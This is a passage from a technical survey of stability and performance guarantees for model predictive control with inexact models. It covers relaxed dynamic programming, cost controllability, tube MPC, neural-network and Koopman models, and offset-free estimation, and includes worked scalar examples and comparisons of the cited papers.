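Once the input has limits, the feedback is no longer linear and the Riccati iteration does not describe it. Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems*, use relaxed dynamic programming instead. They show that the model's value function still falls on the real plant, by at least a fraction 1 − ξ_N − η_N of each step's cost. Here η_N is the loss due to the finite horizon and shrinks as N grows. The loss due to model error, ξ_N, grows with N. If the two add up to less than 1, the loop is stable and its total cost is at most

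[(1 + α_N)V∞ + β_N] / (1 − ξ_N − η_N),

where V∞ is the optimal cost on the true plant, and α_N and β_N vanish when the model is exact. Because β_N does not shrink with the starting state, the bound says little about relative performance for starts close to the target.

Liu and colleagues test the bound on an unstable plant with two states and an input between −0.1 and 0.1. With errors of up to 0.005 in each matrix, the bound was lowest at N = 7 among horizons from 6 to 10. The actual cost was only about 0.02 to 0.05 per cent above the optimum and hardly depended on the horizon, so choosing N = 7 made no practical difference to the plant. They attribute the gap between the bound and the actual cost to the many inequalities in the proof, each of which loosens the bound.

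Part of the growth with N comes from comparing predictions without feedback. The Riccati iteration includes feedback at each step, so its accumulated error stays below a fixed limit. For nonlinear systems, *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) also obtains bounds that hold uniformly over all horizons, by proving that stability counteracts the accumulation of error.

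*Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* (Liu, Shi and De Schutter, 2024) removes the constant β_N for linear plants with input limits that are inactive at the target. This leaves a bound on the ratio of the controller's cost to the optimal cost. Minimising that ratio over N gives a candidate horizon, which the paper recommends only as a coarse starting point for tuning.

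## Stability proofs for nonlinear systems with an inexact model

A Riccati equation cannot give the value function V_N for a neural network model. Solving the planning problem at one state gives V_N only at that state, but a stability proof depends on how V_N behaves throughout a region. Proofs for nonlinear systems therefore use inequalities, and most start from relaxed dynamic programming, which the previous section used for linear plants with input limits.

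### Relaxed dynamic programming

With an exact model and an infinite horizon, Bellman's principle makes V fall at each step by exactly the stage cost ℓ(x, u), the cost of that step. Relaxed dynamic programming requires only a fraction α of that fall:

V(x_(k+1)) ≤ V(x_k) − αℓ(x_k, u_k), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

Adding these inequalities over all steps cancels the intermediate values of V and shows that α times the total cost is at most V(x₀). A plan of N steps leaves out all later costs, so V_N ≤ V∞, and the total cost is at most V∞(x₀)/α. With α = 0.5, the total cost is at most twice the optimum. If the plant differs from the model, V∞ is the optimal cost on the model, and comparing it with the plant's optimum requires a further argument.

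As in continuous time, the inequality also gives a decay rate. If the stage cost is |x|² + uᵀRu and V(x) ≤ B|x|² for some constant B, each step multiplies V by at most 1 − α/B, so

|x_k| ≤ √B (1 − α/B)^(k/2) |x₀|.

For the scalar plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u from the previous section, with cost x² + u², an exact model and no terminal cost, the controller with N = 1 applies no input, α is −0.44 and the state diverges. With N = 2, α is 0.81, and with N = 3 it is 0.98.

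### From the model to the plant

The general proof has five steps.

1. On the model, V falls by at least αℓ(x, u). The horizon has to be long enough for this, or the plan needs suitable terminal conditions.
2. The plant moves to y = f(x, u) instead of the predicted state z = f̂(x, u). By the proportional error bound, |y − z| ≤ c(|x| + |u|).
3. V is continuous, and for a quadratic cost the continuity takes the form V(y) − V(z) ≤ 2M|z||y − z| + K|y − z|², with constants M and K.
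4. Both |x|² and |u|² are at most a multiple of ℓ(x, u), and |z| is at most a multiple of |x|. The increase in step 3 is therefore at most ξℓ(x, u), where ξ tends to zero with c.
5. On the plant, V falls by at least (α − ξ)ℓ(x, u). If ξ < α, the state converges exponentially.

The fourth step fails with a uniform error bound, because the stage cost vanishes at the target while the permitted error does not.

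As a numerical example, suppose the model is still x⁺ = 1.2x + u and the horizon is N = 3, but the plant is x⁺ = 1.3x + 0.9u, so c = 0.1. From x = 1, the controller applies u = −0.76 at a stage cost of 1.58. The model predicts a next state of 0.44, but the plant moves to 0.62. V₃ starts at 1.91 and would fall to 0.37 at the predicted state, but it falls only to 0.73 on the plant. The model error therefore reduces the decrease in V₃ by 0.23 times the stage cost, which lowers α from 0.98 to 0.75. The total cost on the plant is 2.54, about 7 per cent above the lowest possible for that plant.

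The error bound normally holds only in some region. The proof then covers starting points in the largest set of the form V(x) ≤ constant that fits inside the region. Since V keeps falling, the state cannot leave that set.

### Cost controllability

The first step rests on cost controllability, which means that V_N(x) ≤ B_N|x|² for every horizon N, with multipliers B_N that stay below some limit B. If all of them equal B, the formula that Schimperna and colleagues use for the fraction on an exact model reduces to

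α_N = 1 − (B − 1)^N / (B^(N−1) − (B − 1)^(N−1)).

For B = 5 this becomes positive at N = 9, the same threshold as for the routing networks described earlier.

Cost controllability is a property of the dynamics, so it may hold for the plant and fail for the model, or the reverse. Schimperna and colleagues prove that a small enough proportional error preserves it. They take an input sequence that brings the plant to the target cheaply and apply the same inputs to the model. The gap e_k between the two trajectories satisfies

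e_(k+1) ≤ c(|x_k| + |u_k|) + (L_f + c)e_k.

The states and inputs on the right-hand side already appear in the plant's cost, and cost controllability bounds that cost. Summing over the horizon gives the model a multiplier equal to B_N plus one term proportional to c and another proportional to c².

Both extra terms contain powers of L_f + c and may grow without bound as N increases. The result therefore covers only horizons up to a chosen maximum, which is enough to prove stability for a controller with that maximum horizon. Once stability is proved, the controller's inputs have bounded total cost, and Schimperna and colleagues use this to obtain a single multiplier for every horizon.

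The argument also works with the plant and model swapped. This is the useful direction in practice, because an engineer can test cost controllability on the model by simulation and then, if c is small enough, infer it for the unknown plant.

### Models built from inputs and outputs

Many plants have states that no sensor measures. Bold, Schimperna and colleagues treat this case in *Exponential stability of data-driven nonlinear MPC based on input/output models*. Their model predicts the next output y from the last ν outputs and the last ν − 1 inputs, and these past values form the state x. The stage cost penalises only the output and the input.

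Such a cost can be small while the state is still far from the target, so V_N need not fall at every step. The proof adds a second function W, a weighted sum of the recent squared outputs and inputs. For ν = 2 with unit weights it is

W = y(t)² + ½y(t−1)² + u(t−1)².

One step later the oldest terms have dropped out and the others have lost weight, so

W(x⁺) ≤ ((ν − 1)/ν) W(x) + ℓ(y⁺, u).

W alone may rise by up to the new stage cost, but V_N falls by about the same amount on the model, so V_N + W falls by a fraction of W and serves as the Lyapunov function. Control theorists call the inequality for W cost detectability, which means that the state must converge if the accumulated cost is finite.

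A longer memory requires a longer horizon. The sufficient condition is

N > 1 + (ln g + ln ν) / (ln(1 + g) − ln(g + (ν − 1)/ν)),

where g measures how expensive the plant is to control, much as B does above. For g = 5 the condition gives 10 steps if ν = 1, 28 if ν = 2 and 49 if ν = 3. From there the proof follows the five steps above, with model error now changing both V_N and W.

### Why a longer plan can weaken the guarantee

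The constants M and K in the third step depend on the horizon. To bound them, Schimperna and colleagues apply one input sequence from both y and z. These inputs are optimal from z, so their cost from y is at least V(y), which is all that an upper bound on V(y) − V(z) needs. The two trajectories can separate by a factor of L, the model's Lipschitz constant, at every step. The resulting M contains the sum

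√B(1 + L + … + L^(N−1)).

For the scalar plant, with L = 1.2 and B = 1.95, this sum is 261 at N = 20. Schimperna and colleagues accordingly describe their guarantee as qualitative. Stability is preserved if the model is accurate enough and the horizon is long enough, but the formulas for the required accuracy and horizon length are conservative.

Liu and colleagues, in *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control*, compare two optimal plans instead. They use a sensitivity result: if the starting state changes by a distance d, the optimal input k steps later changes by at most Hλᵏd, with λ < 1. The guaranteed fraction on the plant is again 1 − ξ_N − η_N. The loss η_N from the finite horizon shrinks roughly as 1/N, while the behaviour of the loss ξ_N from a small model error depends on L:

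- For L < 1 it stays bounded as N grows.
- For L = 1 it grows at most in proportion to N.
- For L > 1 it can grow like L^(2N).

The exponent 2N comes from squaring the state in the cost. In the detailed formula, the part of ξ_N proportional to the error grows like L^N, and only the part proportional to the squared error grows like L^(2N). For L = 1.2 and N = 20, these factors are about 38 and 1,470, but the squared part matters less when the model is very accurate.

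Liu and colleagues call the cost ratio mentioned in the previous section the competitive ratio. It is at most

(1 + min(B − 1, ρ_N)) / (1 − ξ_N − η_N),

where ρ_N limits the relative difference between the value functions of model and plant. The denominator compares the controller's cost with V_N on the model, as in relaxed dynamic programming. The numerator then converts V_N into the plant's optimal cost. If ρ_N is large, the proof uses cost controllability instead: V_N is at most B times the cheapest possible first step, and the plant's optimal cost cannot be lower than that step.

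For nonlinear plants, this ratio requires the extra assumption that, near the target, a parameter error changes the optimal inputs only by an amount proportional to both the error and |x|. Without that assumption, the bound contains an additive term, as in the earlier result for linear plants with input limits.

### Terminal conditions

With the terminal cost and local controller described earlier, α = 1 on the model, so the entire stage cost is available to offset model error. Kuntz and Rawlings study this case in *Beyond inherent robustness*. According to Schimperna and colleagues' summary, the target is asymptotically stable when there are no state constraints, if the parameter error is small enough and leaves the resting point unchanged. Liu and colleagues say that the setting also allows a time-varying plant, and that the proof assumes there are functions that bound the effect of parameter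 error. They derive such bounds from the dynamics and the cost, but for a controller without a designed terminal cost.

The scalar plant shows how much a good terminal cost can help. If the terminal cost F(x) is the model's exact value function, 1.95x², then V_N = 1.95x² at every horizon and the controller always applies u = −0.79x. The worst plant with proportional error c multiplies the state by 0.41 + 1.79c at each step, so V falls whenever c < 0.33. Because V is known, the Lyapunov argument gives the exact limit of stability here without estimating M or K.

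A hard terminal constraint complicates the second step. The old plan's inputs drive the system from z to the terminal set, but they may not do so from y, so the designer must show that the next planning problem still has a solution.

### One bound for every horizon

Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues prove in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) that a single error threshold can cover all sufficiently long horizons, including an infinite one, although the growing constants suggest that a long plan needs a nearly perfect model. The proof improves the continuity estimate in two ways.

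First, it uses the fact that an optimal plan approaches the target. After each planned step, the remaining optimal cost is at most 1 − 1/B times what it was, so the planned states satisfy

|x_k| ≤ √B (1 − 1/B)^(k/2) |x₀|.

A gap between two trajectories adds less to the cost when the planned state is small, because the main term is the product of the two. With |x|² as the state cost, the constants over n steps become

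M_n = √B × Σ (L√(1 − 1/B))ᵏ and K_n = Σ L^(2k), both summed from k = 0 to n − 1.

For the scalar plant M₂₀ is 8.4, compared with 261 above.

This improvement is not always enough. For L = 1.2, the sum M_n converges only if B is below 3.27. With B = 2, each term is 0.85 times the one before, and the sum converges to 9.3. With B = 5, the factor is 1.07 and the sum diverges. K_n does not contain B, so its terms grow by a factor of 1.44 in both cases.

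The second improvement deals with this divergence by truncating the cost. To bound V_N(y), follow the optimal plan from y for only n steps, where n may be much smaller than N. The plan has by then brought the state close to the target. By cost controllability, finishing from there costs at most F_n|y|², where

F_n = B²(1 − 1/B)^(n−1).

V_N(x) is at least V_n(x), since a longer horizon can only add cost. Writing s = |y − x|/|x|, this gives

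V_N(y) − V_N(x) ≤ [K_n s² + 2M_n s + F_n(1 + s)²] |x|².

The number n appears only in the proof, so one can choose the value that makes the bracket smallest. A larger n reduces the tail F_n but gives the error more time to grow. Let κ(s) be the smallest value of the bracket. Then κ(s) does not depend on N, and it tends to zero as s does, because a smaller error permits a larger n.

The guaranteed fraction on the plant is then

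α = 1 − Bκ(Dc) − B²e^(−N/B), with D = 1/√B + 1/√r,

where r is the smallest eigenvalue of R. The second term is the loss from model error and the third the loss from the finite horizon. The third requires N > 2B ln B even for an exact model, which for B = 5 means 17 steps instead of the 9 given by the sharper formula for α_N. Lengthening the horizon further only improves this guarantee.

The following table applies these formulas to the model x⁺ = 1.2x + u with an infinite horizon. A higher weight on control effort raises B.

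| Effort weight | B | M_n for large n | Best n in the proof | Guaranteed stable for c below | Actually stable for c below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | approaches 8.6 | 7 | 0.020 | 0.33 |
| 6.25 | 5 | diverges | 28 | 0.0004 | 0.22 |

So the guarantee still holds for an infinite horizon, but it is about 16 times too strict in the first case and more than 500 times in the second. Almost all of this excess comes from the continuity estimate. In the first case, the true value function, 1.95x², satisfies the inequality with M = K = 1.95, but the proof has to use M₇ = 6.1 and K₇ = 27. The proof applies the inputs planned for one state to another state without correcting them, so the gap between the states grows by 20 per cent per step, whereas replanned inputs would shrink it. Moldenhauer and colleagues intend to tighten the bound by using the correcting effect of local feedback.

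The same result bounds how far the plant's value function can be from the model's. If the error bound holds everywhere, the plant is cost controllable with a multiplier of at most B/α. If the plant also has the Lipschitz constant L, applying the result again with plant and model exchanged bounds the controller's cost relative to the plant's optimum.

### Discounting future costs

Reinforcement learning usually multiplies the cost k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Discounting helps when the model is inexact because it gives less weight to late predictions, which are the least reliable. In the formulas above, each term of M_n shrinks by a further factor of √γ and each term of K_n by a factor of γ.

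However, discounting also reduces the controller's penalty for future growth. The value function falls more slowly, and the proof must subtract a further B(1 − γ) from the guaranteed fraction before dividing by γ. It therefore requires γ > 1 − 1/B even with an exact model. For the scalar plant with effort weight 1, this bound is γ > 0.49, although the loop is stable down to about γ = 0.16.

The two effects compete. For B = 5, mild discounting slightly raises the guaranteed threshold on c, from 0.00041 without discounting to 0.00046 at γ = 0.95 and 0.00048 at γ = 0.9, but stronger discounting lowers it to 0.00039 at γ = 0.85. These are proven thresholds and do not establish that a discounted controller tolerates more error on the actual plant.

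### What the numerical examples tolerate

Each of the four papers includes simulations, but only two of them state how large the model error is.

| Paper | Plant | Origin of the error | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schimperna and colleagues | Van der Pol oscillator; four water tanks | model fitted to data | not given | converges to numerical precision on the oscillator |
| Bold and colleagues | two water tanks | model fitted to data | not given | V_N + W falls steadily with 500 or more data points |
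| Liu and colleagues | two-state system with tanh terms | altered parameters | 0.001 to 0.01 in the parameters | stable; cost bound valid but loose |
| Moldenhauer and colleagues | inverted pendulum | numerical integration | c ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | proven stable for every N ≥ 45 |

Schimperna and colleagues compare two ways of fitting the same kind of model, one that leaves a small error at the target and one that forces the model to be exact there. They sample the oscillator by taking 25 measurements near each of 352 or 1,327 points. When the oscillator starts from (0.5, 0.5), the first model leaves a constant deviation, which is smaller with more data. With the second model, the deviation falls to about 10⁻¹⁴, the solver's tolerance, as it does with the true equations. This supports the distinction between proportional and uniform bounds, but it does not test how large an error the theorem permits,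 because the paper reports no value for that threshold.

In the four-tank simulation, the more accurate models also bring the levels to the target faster, but doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 steps makes no difference to the speed. On the oscillator, a horizon of 30 steps does give faster convergence than one of 10.

Bold and colleagues test the choice of Lyapunov function on a two-tank example. The controller uses only the level of one tank and plans 20 steps ahead. V_N alone does not fall steadily with any of the three models, which were fitted to 100, 500 and 2,500 data points. V_N + W falls steadily with the two larger data sets but not with 100 points. Convergence is faster with more data, though still slower than with the exact model.

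The system simulated by Liu and colleagues is

x₁⁺ = −0.99x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.85 tanh(x₁) + 0.995 tanh(x₂) + 0.01u,

with u between −0.05 and 0.05. It is a weak test of stability. The input changes the state by at most 0.0005 per step, and near the target the deviation shrinks by about 8 per cent per step on average with no input at all. The simulations are more informative about cost. The competitive ratio grows linearly for small parameter errors and roughly quadratically above 0.005. For a given size of error, its direction affects the cost more than the horizon does.

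The numerical bound in this example also uses a doubtful value for the model's Lipschitz constant L. Liu and colleagues set L to 0.995, but the Jacobian at the target has a Euclidean norm of 1.55, so L must be at least 1.55. With L = 1.55 and N = 10, the factor L^(2N) is about 6,000 instead of 0.9. The plotted bound is therefore too optimistic, but the theorem and the simulated costs are unaffected.

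Moldenhauer and colleagues give the only example with a calculated proportional constant. Their plant is a pendulum held upright and sampled every 0.1 time units. The model replaces the exact motion over each interval with a single step of a standard fourth-order integration method. They obtain L ≈ 1.076 and B ≈ 9.6, and their theorem guarantees stability for horizons of at least 45 steps. The earlier theorem by Liu and colleagues covers only a small range of horizons for the same pendulum.

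With these constants, the tolerated error for an infinite horizon is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ with γ = 0.95. A good integration method can meet these limits, but a fitted model with a proportional error of 0.1 per cent would exceed the first by a factor of more than 100. The constants come from evaluations on a grid of states, which is strong numerical evidence but does not rule out larger values between the grid points.

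### What a neural network can satisfy

Lipschitz continuity is the easiest assumption to meet. A network with a standard activation function such as tanh or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has a finite Lipschitz constant, and the product of the norms of its weight matrices is an upper bound. For a neural ODE sampled with a constant input over each interval τ, Gronwall's inequality bounds the constant of one step by e^(Lτ). With L = 2 and τ = 0.1, this is 1.22, close to the value in the examples above. Schimperna and colleagues also need a single bound on L that holds for the whole sequence of increasingly accurate models. Training alone does not ensure this, since a network may fit its data more closely by becoming steeper between data points.

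One subtraction can make a learned model exact at the target. If the plant is known to rest at the origin without input, an engineer can replace a discrete-time network f̂(x, u) with f̂(x, u) − f̂(0, 0), which is zero at (0, 0). The same subtraction works for the right-hand side of a neural ODE. In both cases the engineer must know the input that holds the plant at its target, and an error in that input acts as a constant disturbance.

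If the model is exact at the target and the plant and network are both Lipschitz continuous, a finite c exists on a bounded region. Showing that c is small enough is much harder, because c depends on the slope of the error as well as its size at the training points.

Cost controllability can be checked on the network without knowing the plant. Moldenhauer and colleagues estimated B by simulating a simple feedback controller from a grid of starting states. The controller need not be optimal, because the cost of any controller that reaches the target is an upper bound on the optimal cost. The same method works for a network with few state variables, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables.

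Liu and colleagues make assumptions that fit neural networks less well. They describe the plant and the model as the same function with different parameters, so if the model is a neural network, the plant must be a network with exactly the same architecture. The function must also be twice differentiable, which allows tanh activations but excludes ReLU. The optimal plan must also vary smoothly with the starting state, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the required constants are hard to identify theoretically. The proofs by Schimperna, Moldenhauer and their colleagues don't require the plan to vary smoothly, because they use the same input sequence for both of the starting states they compare.

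All four proofs assume that the optimiser finds the best plan. With a nonlinear network, the planning problem usually has several local minima, and the solver may return one that is not the global minimum. The cost of the plan that the controller carries out is then no longer V_N as defined in the proof, so V_N is not guaranteed to decrease.

No sensor measures the internal memory of a recurrent network. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) proposes treating the difference between the plant's output and the network's output as a bounded disturbance. If the plant and network are both stable, such a bound exists, and the controller can tighten its output limits by the size of the bound. This keeps the plant within its limits but does not prove convergence to the target. The paper lists finding a tight bound on the difference and proving stability despite that difference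 as open problems. The input-output proof by Bold and colleagues uses recorded inputs and outputs as the state instead of the internal memory. It therefore applies to a feedforward network that takes this history as its input, if c is small enough.

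## State constraints and errors that persist at the target

The proofs in the previous section reuse an old plan's inputs from a state that the plan did not predict. This affects only the cost if there are no state constraints, but if there are, the inputs may carry the system past a limit, and the planning problem may no longer have a solution. The proofs also assume that the model error vanishes at the target. A robot arm carrying an unmodelled load violates this assumption, because the load pulls on the arm even when it is at rest.

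### A stable loop with no robustness

Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright point out that most industrial controllers ignore disturbances when they plan. In *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*, Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004) showed that a controller designed this way can make the target asymptotically stable when the model is exact, yet lose that stability under arbitrarily small disturbances.

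MPC often produces a discontinuous feedback, as Teel notes in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*. One of Teel's examples has two state variables:

x₁⁺ = x₁(1 − u) and x₂⁺ = |x|u, with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1.

The controller plans two steps ahead, and each plan must end exactly at the origin. If x₁ is not zero, the only such plan applies u = 1, which sets x₁ to zero and x₂ to |x|, the state's distance from the origin, and then u = 0, which sets x₂ to zero. If x₁ is already zero, the best plan applies u = 0 immediately. With the exact model, the state therefore reaches the origin in at most two steps from any starting point. For example, it moves from (1, 1) to (0, 1.41) and then to (0, 0).

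Suppose the plant adds 0.001 to x₁ at every step. After the first step the state is (0.001, 1.41). Since x₁ is not zero, the controller applies u = 1 again, and the state returns to almost the same point. This repeats forever, even though each new plan ends at the target. Adding 10⁻⁹ instead of 0.001 has the same effect.

An earlier conference paper by the same group, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), identifies the features responsible for zero robustness. The planning problem includes either state constraints or a terminal constraint combined with a short horizon, and the value function and the feedback must jump somewhere inside the region where plans exist. In Teel's example, the feedback jumps from 1 to 0 on the line x₁ = 0. Linear models with convex constraints, such as upper and lower limits on each variable, do not have this problem.

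MPC can be robust even when its value function has a jump. Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, study the system x₁⁺ = x₁ + u, x₂⁺ = x₂ + u³, with three-step plans that must end at the origin. The value function jumps along the curve x₂ = x₁³/9, except at the origin itself. But the first step of each plan takes the state into a region that does not touch this curve. The region and the curve get closer together near the origin, but the jump also gets smaller there. Small disturbances can therefore push the state across the curve only where the jump is small.

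### Why a terminal region helps

Rawlings (2025) presents a more general argument in *Nonlinear model predictive control* that needs neither a continuous value function nor a continuous feedback. It compares costs for one fixed input sequence, whose cost varies continuously with the starting state even where the lowest cost jumps.

The sequence is the patched plan from the classical proof, which ends with one step of the local controller. From the predicted state, it costs less than the old plan by at least the stage cost ℓ(x, u). From the real state, it may cost slightly more. Hence

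V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x, u) + σ(|w|),

where σ tends to zero with the model error w. This inequality implies input-to-state stability, provided that the patched plan meets the constraints from the real state.

Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, meet that condition by defining the terminal set as all states whose terminal cost F is below some level. The local controller moves every point on the boundary of this set into its interior, so the patched plan ends strictly inside and a small error cannot push it out. The terminal set in Teel's example is a single point, which has no interior, so any error makes the patched plan miss it.

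Their theorem also drops the assumption, made by the proofs in the previous section, that the optimiser finds the best plan. The solver may start from the patched plan and return any admissible plan that costs no more. Very close to the target, the returned plan's cost must also be no higher than F(x).

However, the theorem guarantees only that some error is tolerable, without giving its size, and it does not allow hard state constraints. Allan and colleagues replace those constraints with penalties large enough that the optimiser violates a limit only when no plan can avoid it. The controller can then always find a plan, but the plant may exceed the limit.

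### A tube around the plan

If the plant must never exceed a limit, the controller has to leave room for model error. Tube MPC does this by surrounding the planned trajectory with a region, called the tube, that is certain to contain the real trajectory. For example, take the scalar model x⁺ = 1.2x + u with the limit |x| ≤ 1.

1. Bound the error. Suppose that one step of the model is wrong by at most ε = 0.05 everywhere the plant may go.
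2. Choose a feedback that counteracts deviations from the plan. The plan consists of states z and inputs v, and the plant receives u = v − 0.4(x − z). The deviation e = x − z then follows e⁺ = 0.8e + w.
3. Compute the tube. The deviation is at most 0.05 after one step and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.09 after two. It never exceeds 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25.
4. Tighten the constraints. The planned state must satisfy |z| ≤ 0.75. The planned input must likewise stay 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 inside its own limits.
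5. Plan on the model within the tightened limits, and start the next plan from the predicted state z⁺ instead of the measured one.

Because z follows the model exactly, the classical proof of recursive feasibility applies to it unchanged. The planned state converges to the target. The real state stays within 0.25 of the planned state, so it converges to the interval from −0.25 to 0.25.

If the limit is 0.2 instead of 1, the tube is wider than the space available, so no plan is feasible, not even one that stays at the target. The plant really would break this limit under a constant error of 0.05, which would move it from 0 towards 0.25. With a contraction factor of 0.8, a limit of 0.2 requires an error below 0.04.

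A stronger feedback also helps. The following table shows the radius of the tube for ε = 0.05.

| Feedback on deviations | Factor per step | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.2 | 0.37 | 9.3 | none |
| −0.4(x − z) | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −0.79(x − z) | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

If the prediction includes no feedback, the tube is too wide for the original limit of 1 from the ninth step on. The real controller would measure and correct the deviation long before then, but the planning problem does not account for those corrections.

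### Tubes for nonlinear models

For a linear model, the deviation follows the same equation wherever the plan goes. A neural network has to be linearised around the plan, and the error of the linearisation grows with the width of the tube. If h is the largest second derivative of the model under the chosen feedback, this error is at most ½hr² in a tube of radius r. In one dimension the radius then follows

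r⁺ = qr + ½hr² + ε,

where q is the contraction factor. It settles at a finite value only if 2hε ≤ (1 − q)². For q = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, a curvature of h = 0.3 widens the tube from 0.25 to 0.33. Above h = 0.4 the tube grows without limit. A single worst-case h for the whole region can therefore rule out every plan, whereas a bound computed around each planned state may leave room. The optimiser must recompute such local bounds for every plan that it considers, so they have to be fast as well as tight.

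Gaussian-process models make the error bound depend on the state. They predict the next state together with a standard deviation, which is small near the training data and larger elsewhere. The controller can use a multiple of this standard deviation as ε. If it uses two standard deviations and q = 0.8, then where the standard deviation is 0.01, the tube has a radius of 0.1 and fits within a limit of 0.2. Where the standard deviation is 0.05, the radius is 0.5 and no plan is feasible. The optimiser therefore avoids regions with little data, at least when a limit is close.

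The resulting guarantee holds only with some probability, which depends on whether the standard deviation describes the real error correctly. Recursive feasibility is also harder to prove because the patched plan starts from a slightly different state and passes through points with different standard deviations, so the tube around it may be wider than the old one.

### Replanning from the measured state

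The tube controller above uses measurements only through its fixed feedback. Many designs instead start each plan from the measured state and tighten the limits more for later predictions. If L is the model's Lipschitz constant, a prediction j steps ahead must stay inside the limits by

ε(1 + L + … + L^(j−1)),

which is the accumulated error from the discrete Gronwall inequality. After one step, a state that was j + 1 steps ahead is only j steps ahead, so its required margin falls by εLʲ. The real state differs from the predicted one by at most ε, and this gap grows to at most εLʲ over the next j steps. The reduction in the margin therefore covers the gap exactly, and the rest of the old plan still meets the limits.

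The last step of the patched plan needs separate treatment. Magni and Scattolini, in *Robustness and Robust Design of MPC for Nonlinear Discrete-Time Systems*, use two nested sets. The local controller takes every state with F ≤ α to a state with F ≤ α′ in one step, and each plan must end in the smaller set. The design works if

ε ≤ (α − α′) / (L_F L^(N−1)),

where L_F is the Lipschitz constant of F. For the scalar model, let F = 1.95x² and let the larger set be |x| ≤ 0.5. The feedback u = −0.79x shrinks it to |x| ≤ 0.205. The permitted error is then 0.10 for plans of 5 steps but only 0.0065 for plans of 20. Magni and Scattolini warn that this approach can be extremely conservative and that a solution may not even exist.

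Min-max MPC minimises the cost under the worst possible sequence of errors. If the controller plans a single input sequence for all possible errors, the feasibility problem remains, so it has to plan feedback rules instead, which makes the optimisation much harder. Allan and colleagues cite findings that min-max designs require a lot of computation and often perform poorly.

### Convergence to the target within limits

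Constraint tightening with a uniform error bound normally gives only practical stability. *Stability of data-driven Koopman MPC with terminal conditions* (Schimperna, Bold and colleagues, 2025) adds a proportional bound and proves exponential stability. The uniform bound determines the margins and secures recursive feasibility, while the proportional bound ensures that the value function decreases all the way to the target.

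The model uses the Koopman operator, which represents a nonlinear system by its linear but infinite-dimensional action on functions of the state. Kernel functions, one centred at each data point, approximate this operator from data. Linearising the learned model at the target gives the terminal cost and the terminal set. With these, the stability proof holds for any horizon length.

However, the tightening limits how long the horizon can be. Schimperna and colleagues simulate the Van der Pol oscillator with both states limited to ±1.9, and sample it around 352 or 1,327 points, as in the experiment in the previous section.

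| Sampled points | Estimated ε | Estimated L | Longest reported horizon | Margin at that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 352 | 0.05 | 2.27 | 4 steps | 1.0 |
| 1,327 | 0.005 | 1.75 | 9 steps | 1.0 |

Reducing the error tenfold and using a smaller Lipschitz constant adds only five steps to the horizon, and each step lasts 0.05 time units. Most of the tightening comes from the learned model's large Lipschitz constant. The simulated oscillator itself magnifies a gap between two states by a factor of less than 1.1 per step. A model with a Lipschitz constant of 1.1 would allow 16 steps even with the larger error of 0.05. Schimperna and colleagues name this growing margin as the main drawback of their method and suggest basing the tightening on a stabilising feedback, as in tube MPC.

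With four-step plans, the models that were exact at the target again brought the state much closer to it than the other models did. The error bounds were estimates for the simulated system, so the simulation does not certify the controller.

If the controller tightens a recurrent network's output limits by a bound on the network's output error, a larger bound likewise leaves less room for a feasible plan. According to *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, whether any feasible plan remains depends mainly on how conservative the bound is. For the network with 25 internal states discussed earlier, a one-step error of 0.01 led to a bound of 0.5. If the output were one of those states, with limits of ±0.4, no feasible plan would remain. The controller must also estimate the network's internal state with an observer, and the paper calls for research on the observer's convergence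 when the model is wrong.

### Neural ODEs with guaranteed bounds

Two controllers combine a neural ODE with an explicit guarantee. One, from *Learning-based MPC of sampled-data systems with partially unknown dynamics* (Han, Guo and Kommuri, 2025), controls a plant with known equations but unknown parameters that change over time. The neural ODE learns from irregularly timed measurements how these parameters change. The controller guarantees ultimate boundedness, meaning that the state enters a fixed region around the target after a finite time and stays there.

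Han and colleagues derive their conditions from the Gronwall–Bellman inequality, another name for the Gronwall inequality. A simple case shows how such a condition works. Suppose that with an exact model the controller multiplies the deviation by q < 1 over each control interval τ. By Gronwall's inequality, an error of at most ε adds no more than

δ = ε(e^(Lτ) − 1)/L,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. The deviation then satisfies |x⁺| ≤ q|x| + δ at successive measurements, so it eventually falls below any level above δ/(1 − q). For the reactor with a constant push of 0.05 and τ = 0.1, this formula gives the deviation of 0.040 found earlier.

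Convergence to the target itself would need a stronger assumption. A changing parameter can move the plant's resting point, and an error in the parameter's predicted value then acts as a disturbance at the target. Han and colleagues illustrate the method and its quantitative stability analysis with two practical examples.

*Stable predictive control of continuous stirred-tank reactors using deep learning* trains a neural ODE on sampled data from a chemical process, then trains a second network as a control Lyapunov function, which some admissible input can always decrease. The MPC uses this function to secure stability. Lyapunov-based MPC typically constrains the chosen input to lower the function at least as fast as a reference controller would, so stability does not depend on a long horizon or on the value function.

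The function decreases on the learned model in continuous time, but the real controller holds each input constant until the next measurement. The paper therefore derives conditions under which the function still works for the real process despite model error and the held inputs. It adds tubes to account for error propagation and for the risk of applying the function in a larger region. The model need not be linear in the input. A numerical simulation of a chemical process supports the method, but it cannot show whether the error bounds would hold in a real reactor.

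### Estimating a persistent error

All the guarantees based on a uniform bound accept some leftover deviation. Offset-free MPC removes it by estimating the error during operation. Son, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control*, describe the standard version for linear models. It adds a constant disturbance d to the model and repeats three steps:

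1. Compare the latest measurement with the model's prediction, and correct the estimates of the state and of d.
2. Compute the state and input at which the model, including the estimated d, would rest with the output at its desired value.
3. Plan towards this resting point instead of the original one.

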